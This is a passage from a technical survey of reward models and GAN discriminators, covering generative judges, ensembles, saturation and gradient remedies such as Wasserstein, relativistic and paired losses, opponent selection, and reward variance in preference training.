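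They also found that comparing answers to different prompts helped, especially when answers to the same prompt were very similar. Such comparisons would put the scores for an answer about tides and an answer about tax law on the same scale, which comparisons within a single prompt can't do. However, judging which of those two answers is better would be harder for a person than for a reward model.

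Changing the loss may matter less than improving the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested reward models derived from the 27-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. Every variant with a modified loss did worse on average than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

### Judges that write before they decide

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it can check a calculation or list a prompt's requirements. The name is slightly misleading because most of these models return a choice rather than a number.

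Mahan and colleagues were among the first to train these models, in October 2024. They started with Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with the preferences in a held-out test set 52 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 per cent when it reasoned first. Training it on reasoning that had led to correct verdicts made no difference, but training it to prefer such reasoning over reasoning that had led to wrong verdicts raised agreement to 74 per cent. This was about the same as a scalar model, but on unfamiliar kinds of task the generative models did 10 to 45 per cent better than scalar ones. Each of these verdicts was a majority vote over 32 written judgements, so the improvement took a lot of compute.

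Two benchmarks from 2024 have become standard for such comparisons. RewardBench tests how often a discriminator picks the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench adds subtle errors and misleading differences in style. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao et al., November 2026) reports 87.2 per cent on RewardBench and 75.7 per cent on RM-Bench for a judge that lists criteria, compares the answers on each one and then picks a winner. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang et al., November 2026) reports 86.1 and 76.1 per cent for a judge that first lists the differences between the answers and separates those that matter from differences in length or formatting.

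Both judges are built on the language model Qwen3-8B. A scalar model with the same base, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of July 2025, scores 93.7 and 82.6. The best model in that series, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B, scores 96.0 on RM-Bench and 86.5 on RewardBench 2, a harder test from 2025. *RightDiff* claims to surpass all open reward models but leaves this series out of its comparison. The Skywork models learned from 26 million comparisons, hundreds of times as many as either judge, so these results don't show that scalar models are better in principle.

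Other generative models do well where answers can be checked. The best 7-billion-parameter judge in *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) averaged 81.3 per cent on the safety, mathematics and code parts of RM-Bench in October 2026. It scored only 61 per cent on the benchmark's ordinary chat comparisons, which are closest to the tasks people need preference training for.

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training a scalar and a generative model from the same base model on the same 40,500 comparisons. The generative model ranked answers much better, although it also learned from the raters' written explanations. Most of this lead disappeared when they used each model to train a generator. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a generator's answers with those of a fixed opponent, the generator trained with the scalar model won 30.5 per cent of the time and the one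 trained with the generative model won 31.4 per cent.

The reason may be how the researchers converted the verdict into a reward. They used the probability of the verdict token, but after a page of reasoning in favour of answer A, the probability of "A" tends to be close to 1 whether A is slightly or vastly better. When they instead counted each answer's wins against the generator's other answers, the win rate rose to 36.4 per cent. With 16 answers, this count gives 16 possible levels of reward.

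The reasoning may also be unreliable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts on individual criteria with verdicts derived from human feedback. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the final choice, accuracy on that choice rose from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, but accuracy on the criteria fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The judge seems to have learned to pick a winner by other means and then write criteria to match. To address this, they trained a separate model to judge one criterion at a time without seeing the final choice, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model. They also used reference lists to guide the judge's choice of criteria. Accuracy rose to 76.7 per cent on the final choice and 65.8 per cent on the criteria.

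Written judgements also take far more tokens than scores. The judgements in *RM-OPD* averaged 3,488 tokens, or 4,395 in a version that was 1.7 points more accurate. At 4,395 tokens each, comparing all 120 pairs among 16 answers would take about 527,000 tokens. If each answer is 500 tokens long, that is 66 times as much text as the generator wrote.

### Ensembles and uncertainty

A discriminator may predict a 50 per cent preference because raters are evenly split, or because its training data included nothing like the outputs being compared. An ensemble can help to distinguish these cases. If five discriminators all predict 50 per cent, the raters probably disagree, but if some predict 10 per cent and others 90, the training data were not enough to determine the preference.

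Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble in 2017. They trained each member on a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so each sample contained about 63 per cent of the distinct comparisons, some more than once. They put the members' scores on a common scale and averaged them, and used the disagreement between members to choose which pairs to show to raters. A version that needs less compute gives one network several scalar heads, each with its own random starting weights and its own sample. These heads share most of their parameters, so they are more likely than separate networks to make the same mistakes.

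Each head has its own arbitrary zero point, so comparing score gaps across heads is safer than comparing raw scores. One such gap is how much higher or lower a head scores a new answer than a fixed answer to the same prompt.

Suppose five heads estimate the gap for one answer as 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the gap for a more unusual answer as −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both sets of estimates average 1, but their standard deviations are 0.14 and 1.41. A cautious developer could subtract the standard deviation from the average, which gives rewards of 0.86 and −0.41. Training then rewards the generator less for outputs that only some of the heads score highly.

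This does nothing about errors that all the heads share. If raters tend to prefer confident answers even when they are false, nearly every sample of their choices will contain the same bias, and every head will learn it. Write each head's error as a shared part b plus an individual part with standard deviation s. The average of K heads then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/K

With b = 2, s = 0.5 and five heads, the squared error is 4.05, so the average is typically off by about 2 while the heads differ from each other by only about 0.5. Adding 95 more heads would reduce the squared error only to 4.0025. The ensemble is most misleading in this case, because the heads' close agreement looks like a reason for confidence.

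Askell and colleagues tried to get more variety by training one model on Reddit posts and another on Stack Exchange answers before training both on the same comparisons of summaries. Combining them raised accuracy by only about 0.5 per cent, which would be consistent with the models making mostly the same mistakes. The test used ordinary summaries, so combining the models might still help more on unusual outputs.

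Other estimates of uncertainty have similar limits. An uncertainty head predicts a spread for each score, and a wide spread moves the predicted preference towards 50 per cent. The network learns to give wide spreads where raters' choices are hard to predict, but it may give a narrow one to an output unlike its training data. With a generative judge, one can sample several judgements and count them as votes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, eight votes per pair raised the win rate from 36.4 to 37.8 per cent. But votes from a single model measure how much its verdict varies between samples, and the model can give the same wrong verdict each time.

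### How large the discriminator should be

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a discriminator may be able to train a generator larger than itself. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train versions of InstructGPT with up to 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

Within one series, larger discriminators are usually more accurate, but the gains shrink as size increases. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models based on Qwen3 score 74.4 per cent on RM-Bench with 0.6 billion parameters, 78.7 with 1.7 billion, 81.6 with 4 billion and 82.6 with 8 billion. Data and the choice of base model can matter more than size. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters at 67.6, below the smallest of these V2 models. It lists a V2 model with 8 billion parameters,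 based on Llama, at 92.8.

A discriminator's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't fully show how well it will work in training, because training pushes the generator towards outputs that score well. Wang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter generator with discriminators of 3 and 8 billion parameters. With scalar models, the larger discriminator raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.5 to 33.2 per cent. With generative models and rewards based on probabilities, it raised the win rate from 31.4 to 35.8 per cent, but the generator's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 44.8 to 41.2 per cent. When rewards came from counting wins, the smaller generative model produced a win rate of 36.4 per cent, higher than either of these larger models. The method of turning judgements into rewards can therefore matter as much as nearly tripling the discriminator's size.

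These experiments used only one size of generator, so they can't establish a best ratio. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, since the result also depends on the training set-up. It advises developers to use the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to train their own, instead of downloading the top-ranked model.

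## How a winning discriminator can stop teaching the generator

A discriminator can become so accurate that it no longer helps the generator improve. Researchers first met this problem in GANs. In some of the remedies they tried, the discriminator compares a real image with a generated one and is trained with the same loss as a reward model.

A GAN trains its generator by passing gradients back through the discriminator. Let C(x) be the discriminator's raw score for an image x, so that D(x) = sigmoid(C(x)) is its estimate of the probability that x is real. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient is a product of three factors:

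slope of the loss in C × slope of C in the image × slope of the image in the generator's parameters

Saturation shrinks the slope of the loss. A different problem arises when real and generated images barely overlap, because the slope of C may then say nothing about how to improve the image. (A policy gradient doesn't differentiate through the discriminator, so saturation works differently for language models.)

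### How the original loss saturates

In the original game, the generator is trained to lower log(1 − D) on its own images, where D = sigmoid(C). Since 1 − sigmoid(C) = 1 / (1 + e^C), this loss equals −log(1 + e^C), and its slope with respect to C is −D. When the discriminator rejects an image more confidently, D is closer to 0, so the slope is smaller and the generator learns less from that image.

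Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in 2014 and proposed that the generator lower −log D instead. That loss equals log(1 + e^(−C)), and its slope in C is −(1 − D). Both losses push the score of a generated image upwards, but with very different strength:

| Score C of a generated image | D | Slope of log(1 − D), size | Slope of −log D, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
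| −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| −7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.999 |

At a score of −7, the swapped loss gives a gradient about 1,100 times as large as the original loss does. The two losses also weight the images in a batch differently. Under the original loss, an image that scores 0 has about 550 times as much weight as one that scores −7, so the lowest-scoring images have almost no influence on the generator, whereas under the swapped loss they have the most.

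*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, explains the difference through the cross-entropy loss. This loss goes flat only when a classifier is already right, which is harmless. In the original game, however, the generator maximises the discriminator's cross-entropy, so the loss is flat when the generator is losing. The swap gives each network a strong gradient when it is losing, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

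The original loss is called "saturating" and the swapped one "non-saturating". *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) points out that GAN programs, including the code for the 2014 paper, had used the swapped loss from the beginning. Many criticisms of the "standard" GAN therefore apply only to a version that few people ran.

### When real and generated images barely overlap

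GANs remained hard to train even with the swapped loss. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) offered a geometric explanation in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. If a generator starts from 100 random numbers, its images all lie on a thin surface of at most 100 dimensions within that space. Real photographs seem to lie on thin surfaces too. Two such surfaces will almost never coincide over a whole region, just as two curves drawn at random on a page usually meet only at isolated points.

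Arjovsky and Bottou prove that there is then a perfect discriminator, with D = 1 around every real image and D = 0 around every generated one, except at a negligible set of points where the two sets cross. Changing a generated image slightly in any direction therefore leaves D at 0, so the generator can't learn from D which changes would improve the image.

The generator can stop learning even when its images are very good. When the discriminator is optimal, the generator in the original game minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If the surfaces on which the real and generated images lie do not coincide, this divergence stays at its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, however close together the surfaces are.

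A trained network only approximates the perfect discriminator, but Arjovsky and Bottou show that a good approximation is little better. If D and its slope differ from the perfect ones by less than ε in total, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

M × ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how strongly the generator's images respond to its parameters. The developer therefore faces a dilemma: an inaccurate discriminator gives unreliable gradients, and an accurate one gives hardly any.

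*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* measured how a generator's gradients change as its discriminator improves. The experiment trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. Under the original loss, the generator's gradients shrank by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps.

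They then repeated the measurement with the swapped loss. The gradients grew quickly and became noisier, except when the GAN had already converged, and using them made the images markedly worse in every case. For any one image, the gradients under the two losses differ only by the factor (1 − D)/D, so the growth under the swapped loss shows that the raw score C had become steep and erratic, not flat. The collapse under the original loss must therefore come mainly from saturation.

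One reason is that when the images are perfectly separable, the discriminator can always reduce its loss by widening the score gap, so C has no limit. The same is true of a reward model when every rater agrees. The data also do not determine how C should slope around a generated image. Arjovsky and Bottou model the resulting errors as random noise. In this model, each component of the swapped gradient follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, which has infinite variance. Averaging over a larger batch doesn't help, because the average of independent Cauchy variables is as widely spread as a single one. They concede that the model is too pessimistic, since it treats the errors in D and in D's slope as unrelated.

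They also found that the swapped loss changes the goal. With an optimal discriminator, its gradient is that of

KL(generated, real) − 2 × JS(generated, real)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The minus sign means that the second term pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term heavily penalises images that look fake but barely penalises a generator for leaving out whole kinds of real image. This would help to explain why GANs often produce convincing images with too little variety, a failure called mode collapse or mode dropping.

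Fedus and colleagues argue that a lack of overlap need not stop a GAN from learning. Suppose real and generated values follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 4 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator then has C(x) = 8 − 4x. At x = 4 the score is −8 and D is almost flat, but C still falls by 4 for every unit of x. The generator's gradient with respect to x is therefore about 4 in size under the swapped loss, and about 0.0013 under the original one.

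These two distributions overlap slightly, so Fedus and colleagues also tried a harder case, with real and generated data on parallel lines that never met. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient there, but a GAN with the swapped loss still brought the lines together. Five discriminator updates per generator update caused no vanishing gradients. With 100, the GAN did worse than with 1, 5 or 10, so a discriminator trained far ahead of the generator can still do harm. The fit also worsened in higher dimensions.

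### Keeping the gradient informative

The easiest remedy is to train the discriminator less, but it can't fall too far behind the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator may turn many different random inputs into the same image. Christiano also wrote in early posts that the two networks should stay roughly equal in ability.

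Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to the images, which spreads out both thin surfaces so that they overlap. The best discriminator's gradient then moves generated images towards real ones, with the nearest having the most influence, and away from regions where the generator already produces too many images. The generator's updates must also include the noise, because otherwise the generator can find images that exploit errors the discriminator's training did not penalize. Developers can reduce the noise gradually as the two distributions approach each other.

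*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) replaces the classifier with a discriminator that raises

average C(real) − average C(generated)

while the generator raises the average C of its own images. The slope of the generator's loss in C always has a size of 1, so this loss can't saturate. Without some restriction, however, the discriminator could increase its objective forever by multiplying all its scores. The method therefore requires that C change by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance between images. With a limit of 1, the largest possible difference between the averages is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

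*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance using one real point at 0 and one generated point at t. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.69 for every t other than 0, so it doesn't show that t = 1 is better than t = 10. For positive t, the Wasserstein distance is t. The critic C(x) = −x attains this distance, and its slope gives the generator a direction towards 0 from any distance.

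Contrary to the usual advice, *Wasserstein GAN* recommends training the discriminator as fully as possible, since its gradients become more reliable as it improves. The experiments used five discriminator updates per generator update and kept every weight between −0.01 and 0.01 to limit the discriminator's slope. The paper calls this weight limit "a clearly terrible way" to control the slope, because a loose limit makes the discriminator slow to train and a tight one can make gradients vanish again. Training was also sometimes unstable with high learning rates or momentum-based optimisers.

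The paper reports no mode collapse in its experiments and argues that a fully trained discriminator makes collapse impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the Wasserstein objective doesn't remove mode collapse or guarantee that a neural network will find the best C. A discriminator with restricted weights and five updates per turn may be far from the fully trained one that the argument requires.

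A gradient penalty limits the slope more gently. The best-known version adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

λ × average of (size of the discriminator's slope at x̂ − 1)²

Here x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was designed for Wasserstein GANs, but Fedus and colleagues found that it also improved GANs with the swapped loss, on artificial and real data. It also made them less sensitive to large numbers of discriminator updates. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from smoothing the discriminator, whichever distance the loss is meant to minimise.

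### Comparing a real image with a generated one

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, suggested another reason for the stability of Wasserstein GANs. Their objective depends on the difference between real and generated scores, whereas an ordinary GAN judges each image separately. A relativistic GAN brings this comparison into the ordinary GAN by pairing each real image with a random generated one:

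discriminator's loss = −log sigmoid(C(real) − C(generated))

generator's loss = −log sigmoid(C(generated) − C(real))

The discriminator's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model, with the real image as the chosen output and the generated image as the rejected one.

One of Jolicoeur-Martineau's three arguments for this design is that a discriminator should take into account that half the images in each batch are generated. Suppose a real image scores 8 and a generated one scores 7. An ordinary discriminator rates both as almost certainly real, while a relativistic one gives the real image a 0.73 probability of being the more realistic of the two.

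Another argument for a relativistic discriminator is that training should change D on both real and generated images. As the Jensen-Shannon divergence falls from its maximum to zero, D should fall from 1 to 0.5 on real images and rise from 0 to 0.5 on generated ones. An ordinary generator update only raises D on generated images, and it can push D well past 0.5. A relativistic generator also lowers the probability assigned to the real image, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two images' scores.

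In an ordinary GAN, a real image has a weight of 1 − D in the discriminator's gradient. Once D is close to 1 on real images, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the discriminator may stop learning what makes an image realistic. The paired loss always gives the two scores in a pair gradients of equal size, but both gradients are tiny if the score gap is wide.

The experiments gave mixed results. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's features for real and generated images. A lower score is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the paired loss scored 36.6 and the ordinary loss 40.6 with one discriminator update per generator update. With five discriminator updates and a lower learning rate, the paired loss scored worse, 55.3 against 41.3 for the ordinary loss. In four deliberately unstable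 set-ups, the paired loss did better only in the one with a high learning rate.

Combining the paired loss with a gradient penalty gave the best result, 25.6, with one discriminator update, while a Wasserstein GAN with the same penalty needed five updates to reach 27.8. A variant that compares each image with the average score of the opposite kind did better than simple pairing in several tests, but with a gradient penalty it failed badly, scoring 331.9. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

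Relativistic GANs seemed to have a larger advantage on photographs of cats. At 64 by 64 pixels, the ordinary GAN's FID rose from 17.5 to 310.6 and then fell to 27.7, all within 20,000 steps, and the GAN failed to train at higher resolutions. The averaged relativistic variant worked at all three resolutions tested.

### Asking whether two images come from the same source

Part of that advantage came from a faulty baseline. Tong, Garipov and Jaakkola (2020), in *The Benefits of Pairwise Discriminators for Adversarial Training*, found that the earlier experiments had used a numerically unstable version of the ordinary loss. With a stable version, the ordinary GAN improved greatly at the lowest resolution and could also train at 128 by 128 pixels. The table gives the average FID over nine points in training, including the results for their own design, PairGAN:

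| Method | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, original run | 52.5 | failed | failed |
| Ordinary GAN, stable loss | 23.8 | 40.2 | 209.0 |
| Relativistic, paired | 32.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Relativistic, averaged | 20.5 | 28.5 | 56.6 |
| PairGAN | 16.4 | 21.9 | 45.2 |

The corrected ordinary GAN beats simple pairing at 64 by 64 pixels, but the averaged variant is still ahead. The results for PairGAN and the corrected GAN are averages of three runs, while the relativistic results come from the original single runs.

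PairGAN addresses a different problem from saturation. Suppose the only real data point is 0, the generator produces a single number x, and the discriminator's score is C(x) = ψx. If x reaches 0 while ψ is still positive, the generator has matched the data, but the gradient still pushes x past 0. An ordinary GAN can therefore settle only if both networks reach their final states at the same time.

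PairGAN's discriminator reads two images and estimates the probability that they come from the same source, meaning that both are real or both are generated. Swapping the images makes no difference, so unlike a preference discriminator it doesn't say which is better. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of image x among real and generated images, the generator's loss is

sum over all x and y of (p(x) − q(x)) × log D(x, y) × (p(y) − q(y))

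With PairGAN's loss, the gradient is zero when the generator matches the data, whatever the discriminator does, because p − q, the difference between the two distributions, is zero everywhere. For example, suppose half the real images are red and half are blue, and the generator produces the same mix. If an ordinary discriminator wrongly favours red, making 1 per cent more red images gives a gain proportional to 0.01, so the generator drifts towards red. With PairGAN's loss, the same shift changes the loss only in proportion to 0.01 squared, so the gradient at the match is zero.

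An aligned generator stays aligned under any discriminator, but a given discriminator may not align a generator in the first place or realign it after a disturbance. For that, the loss must rise with every change an aligned generator can make to its distribution. Tong and colleagues call a discriminator with this property "sufficient" and prove that gradient descent with small steps returns the generator to the match if it starts nearby.

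### Whether pairing cures saturation

Since the relativistic loss depends on a gap instead of a single score, pairing might seem to prevent saturation by itself. It doesn't. Suppose a real image scores 3 and a generated one −4, a gap of 7. The generator's gradient depends on which loss it minimises:

| Generator minimises | Slope in C(generated), size | At a gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| log sigmoid(C(real) − C(generated)) | sigmoid(C(generated) − C(real)) | 0.0009 |
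| −log sigmoid(C(generated) − C(real)) | sigmoid(C(real) − C(generated)) | 0.999 |
| −C(generated) | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows the zero-sum game, in which the generator maximises the discriminator's paired loss. This game saturates just as the unpaired game does at a score of −7. The swapped loss in the middle row restores the generator's signal, and so does the raw score in the bottom row, which Wasserstein GANs use.

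Jolicoeur-Martineau used the swapped loss throughout, for both the relativistic GANs and the ordinary GANs in the comparison. That loss already avoids saturation, so the experiments show the effect of adding pairing to it but can't show that pairing itself prevents saturation. PairGAN has a similar safeguard, since its loss for a pair of one real and one generated image contains −log D, which remains steep when the discriminator confidently tells the two apart.

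### What pairing adds

Pairing helps with variety. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, studied a game with two real points and two generated ones. An ordinary discriminator draws a single boundary between real and generated data, so both generated points may cross it near the same real point and stay there. Pairing judges each generated point against its own real partner. Assuming the best possible discriminator for each arrangement, the generator's loss takes these values:

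| Positions of the two generated points | Ordinary loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| One on each real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on a real point, the other elsewhere | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary loss, a generator that has put both points in the same place is stuck, because to reach −0.69 it has to move one of them away, which first raises the loss from −0.48 to −0.35. The same move does not raise the paired loss.

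Sun, Fang and Schwing extend the result to n real points. The ordinary loss has n^n − n! bad local minima, or almost 10 billion for ten points. The paired loss has none, because the generator can reach a perfect match from any arrangement without increasing its loss. In their experiments, the paired loss did better with relatively narrow networks.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find this route. In the two-point game, the paired loss stays at −0.35 until the moving point lands exactly on its target. Pairing has replaced a rise in the loss with a flat stretch, which gives the generator no gradient, just as a perfect discriminator does. In practice, the generator's gradient has to come from the smoothness of the discriminator, so pairing and gradient penalties may work well together.

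### R3GAN, a modern combination

The 2025 system R3GAN combines the two. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, pair real and generated images and add two penalties to the discriminator's loss:

R1 = (γ/2) × average squared slope of C at real images

R2 = (γ/2) × average squared slope of C at generated images

The number γ sets the strength of these penalties, which push the discriminator's slope toward zero, while the Wasserstein penalty pushes it toward 1. Zero is the better target at the end of training, because a discriminator that still slopes when the generator has matched the data will push the generator away from the data again.

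Huang and colleagues prove that pairing alone doesn't guarantee convergence. Take the earlier example with a real point at 0, a generated point at x and a score of ψx. The score at the real point is always 0, so the paired and ordinary games have the same gradients. With very small steps, x² + ψ² stays constant, so x and ψ circle the solution for ever, much like a generator caught in a cycle of preferences. Adding R1 or R2 pulls ψ towards 0, so x and ψ spiral in to the solution instead. More generally, they prove that a paired GAN with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution and takes small enough steps.

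Early in training, the networks are nowhere near the solution, so Huang and colleagues tested the losses on StackedMNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common combinations:

| Discriminator's loss | Combinations generated | KL from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.93 |
| Paired, R1 only | training diverged | – |
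| Ordinary, R1 only | training diverged | – |

Adding R2 made training stable with either loss, and pairing then recovered the missing combinations. With R1 alone, the discriminator's slope exploded on generated images, where R1 doesn't limit it, and varying γ from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. However, R1 alone was enough for stable training on photographs of faces in the same paper.

On those photographs, most of R3GAN's measured improvement came after the change of loss. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN with an FID of 7.5 in their set-up, and removed its many special techniques, which raised the FID to 12.5. The new loss lowered it only to 11.7. Modernising the networks then lowered it to 7.0, though Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

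On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, R3GAN scored 2.09 at 64 by 64 pixels. EDM, a diffusion model that builds each image by gradually removing noise, scored 2.23 and needed 79 passes through its network, while R3GAN needed one. Huang and colleagues did not test higher ImageNet resolutions or large text-to-image tasks.

They write their game as a single quantity that one network raises and the other lowers. Implemented literally, this would shrink the generator's gradient towards zero when the gap between the two scores in a pair is wide. Later systems with paired losses, including *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025), the music system *SAME* (2026) and the video renderer in *AgentGarten* (2026), instead train the generator on the same loss with the two samples swapped. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* also approximates the gradient penalties by adding a little noise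 to an image and penalising the change in the discriminator's score, instead of calculating the slope directly.

R3GAN's recipe doesn't transfer to every task. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) adapted it to fill in missing values in time series and added losses that compare the filled-in values directly with the true ones, but reported a negative result.

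## Whether saturation carries over to training on human preferences

A policy gradient uses the discriminator's scores but not their slope, so the flat scores that stall a GAN's generator do not harm a language model trained this way. Learning still slows when all the answers the model is likely to write get nearly the same reward.

Raw Bradley-Terry scores don't cause saturation by themselves, since only the gaps between them affect the update. Saturation appears when developers convert the scores into win probabilities, or use wins and losses directly as rewards, because the reward then depends on the opponent.

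### Choosing an opponent

Suppose the reward is the chance of beating a weak baseline answer that scores 0. Two answers that score 5 and 6 get rewards of sigmoid(5) = 0.9933 and sigmoid(6) = 0.9975, a difference of 0.004. If they are compared with each other instead, the better one wins with probability 0.73, which is 0.23 above the 0.5 for equal answers. This excess is 55 times as large as the difference in rewards against the baseline. A 2026 algorithm from DeepMind uses it in training.

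If the probabilities were exact, a developer could multiply the small difference by 55. But people and many judge models return only wins and losses, and when the baseline is weak, most of these results reveal little about which answer is better. Each answer needs about 2,000 comparisons with the baseline before the difference in win rates is twice its standard error, while about 15 direct comparisons between the two answers give equally strong evidence. A discriminator that returns probabilities has a similar problem, since an error of half a percentage point can reverse the order of the two answers.

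An opponent that is much too strong is just as unhelpful:

| Opponent's score | Answer scoring 5 wins | Answer scoring 6 wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 5.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| 11 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

A generator's answers should therefore be compared with answers of about the same quality. The easiest source of these is the generator itself. Christiano's training rule already draws both answers from the current generator, so the competing answers improve at the same pace.

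Evaluations of finished models show a similar pattern. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the fixed opponent in a chatbot benchmark. The best and worst models made poor opponents, and a poor choice greatly reduced the benchmark's agreement with human rankings.

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, apply the idea to training. They keep a pool of other language models as opponents and give every model an Elo rating R. The chance of facing opponent M is proportional to

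e^(−|R(generator) − R(M)| / T)

where a small T favours close matches more strongly. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B, started at 1350 and its three opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With T = 200, the opponents' initial chances work out at 78.6, 17.5 and 3.9 per cent. A judge model compares each of the generator's answers with the opponent's, and a win earns a reward of 1. Wins also raise the generator's rating, which moves training towards stronger opponents.

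After 500 training steps, the generators had these win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled figures correct for the judge's liking for long answers:

| Trained against | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weak opponent | 37.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 34.3% |
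| Adaptive pool | 51.2% | 38.0% |
| Scores from a reward model, no opponent | 49.0% | 37.4% |

Training against the weak opponent produced the smallest gain in the raw win rate, as expected from the arithmetic. The length-controlled win rates are much closer together, and after 300 steps the weak opponent led the adaptive pool, 37.5 per cent to 35.0. Strong opponents may therefore have raised the raw win rate partly by making answers longer. The adaptive pool's lead over ordinary reward-model scores is also small, and language models did all the judging.

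At T = 20 the generator faced almost only one opponent at a time, and its win rate fell from 50.8 to 43.6 per cent by step 900. At T = 2,000 the choice of opponent was nearly random, and the generator's rating rose least. Overfitting to a single opponent seems a more likely cause of the fall at T = 20 than a decline in the strongest opponent, which is Zhao and colleagues' explanation. They had generated all the opponents' answers in advance, so the strongest opponent couldn't have changed.

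### Why similar rewards slow learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the problem through reward variance, which measures how far a discriminator separates the answers a generator is likely to give:

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here y and y′ are two independent answers to the same prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

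The result means that a more accurate discriminator can train the generator more slowly. If a discriminator ranks every answer correctly but gives all the likely ones almost the same reward, the generator barely learns. The generator will quickly learn a good answer that gets a much higher reward than the rest, even if the discriminator ranks most of the other answers wrongly.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a generator with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of human preferences. They compared five ordinary discriminators with one that ranked every pair correctly but had compressed rewards. The ordinary discriminators ranked 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the generator's own answers correctly, and their reward variance was 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the perfectly accurate one. The generator improved much more slowly when trained with the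 perfectly accurate discriminator. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with improvement in the true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the generator's own answers. These correlations are based on only a handful of discriminators, including the one whose rewards the researchers had deliberately compressed.

An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. In another experiment, the publicly available discriminator RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every generator tested and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because the discriminator was inaccurate. The best discriminator depended on the generator, since a discriminator can give one generator's answers widely different scores and another's nearly the same score.

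### What dividing by the group's spread does

Multiplying all the rewards by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so it might seem that low variance is only a matter of units. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular form of policy gradient, does this rescaling automatically. The generator writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the weight of each answer in the update, called its advantage, is

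A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

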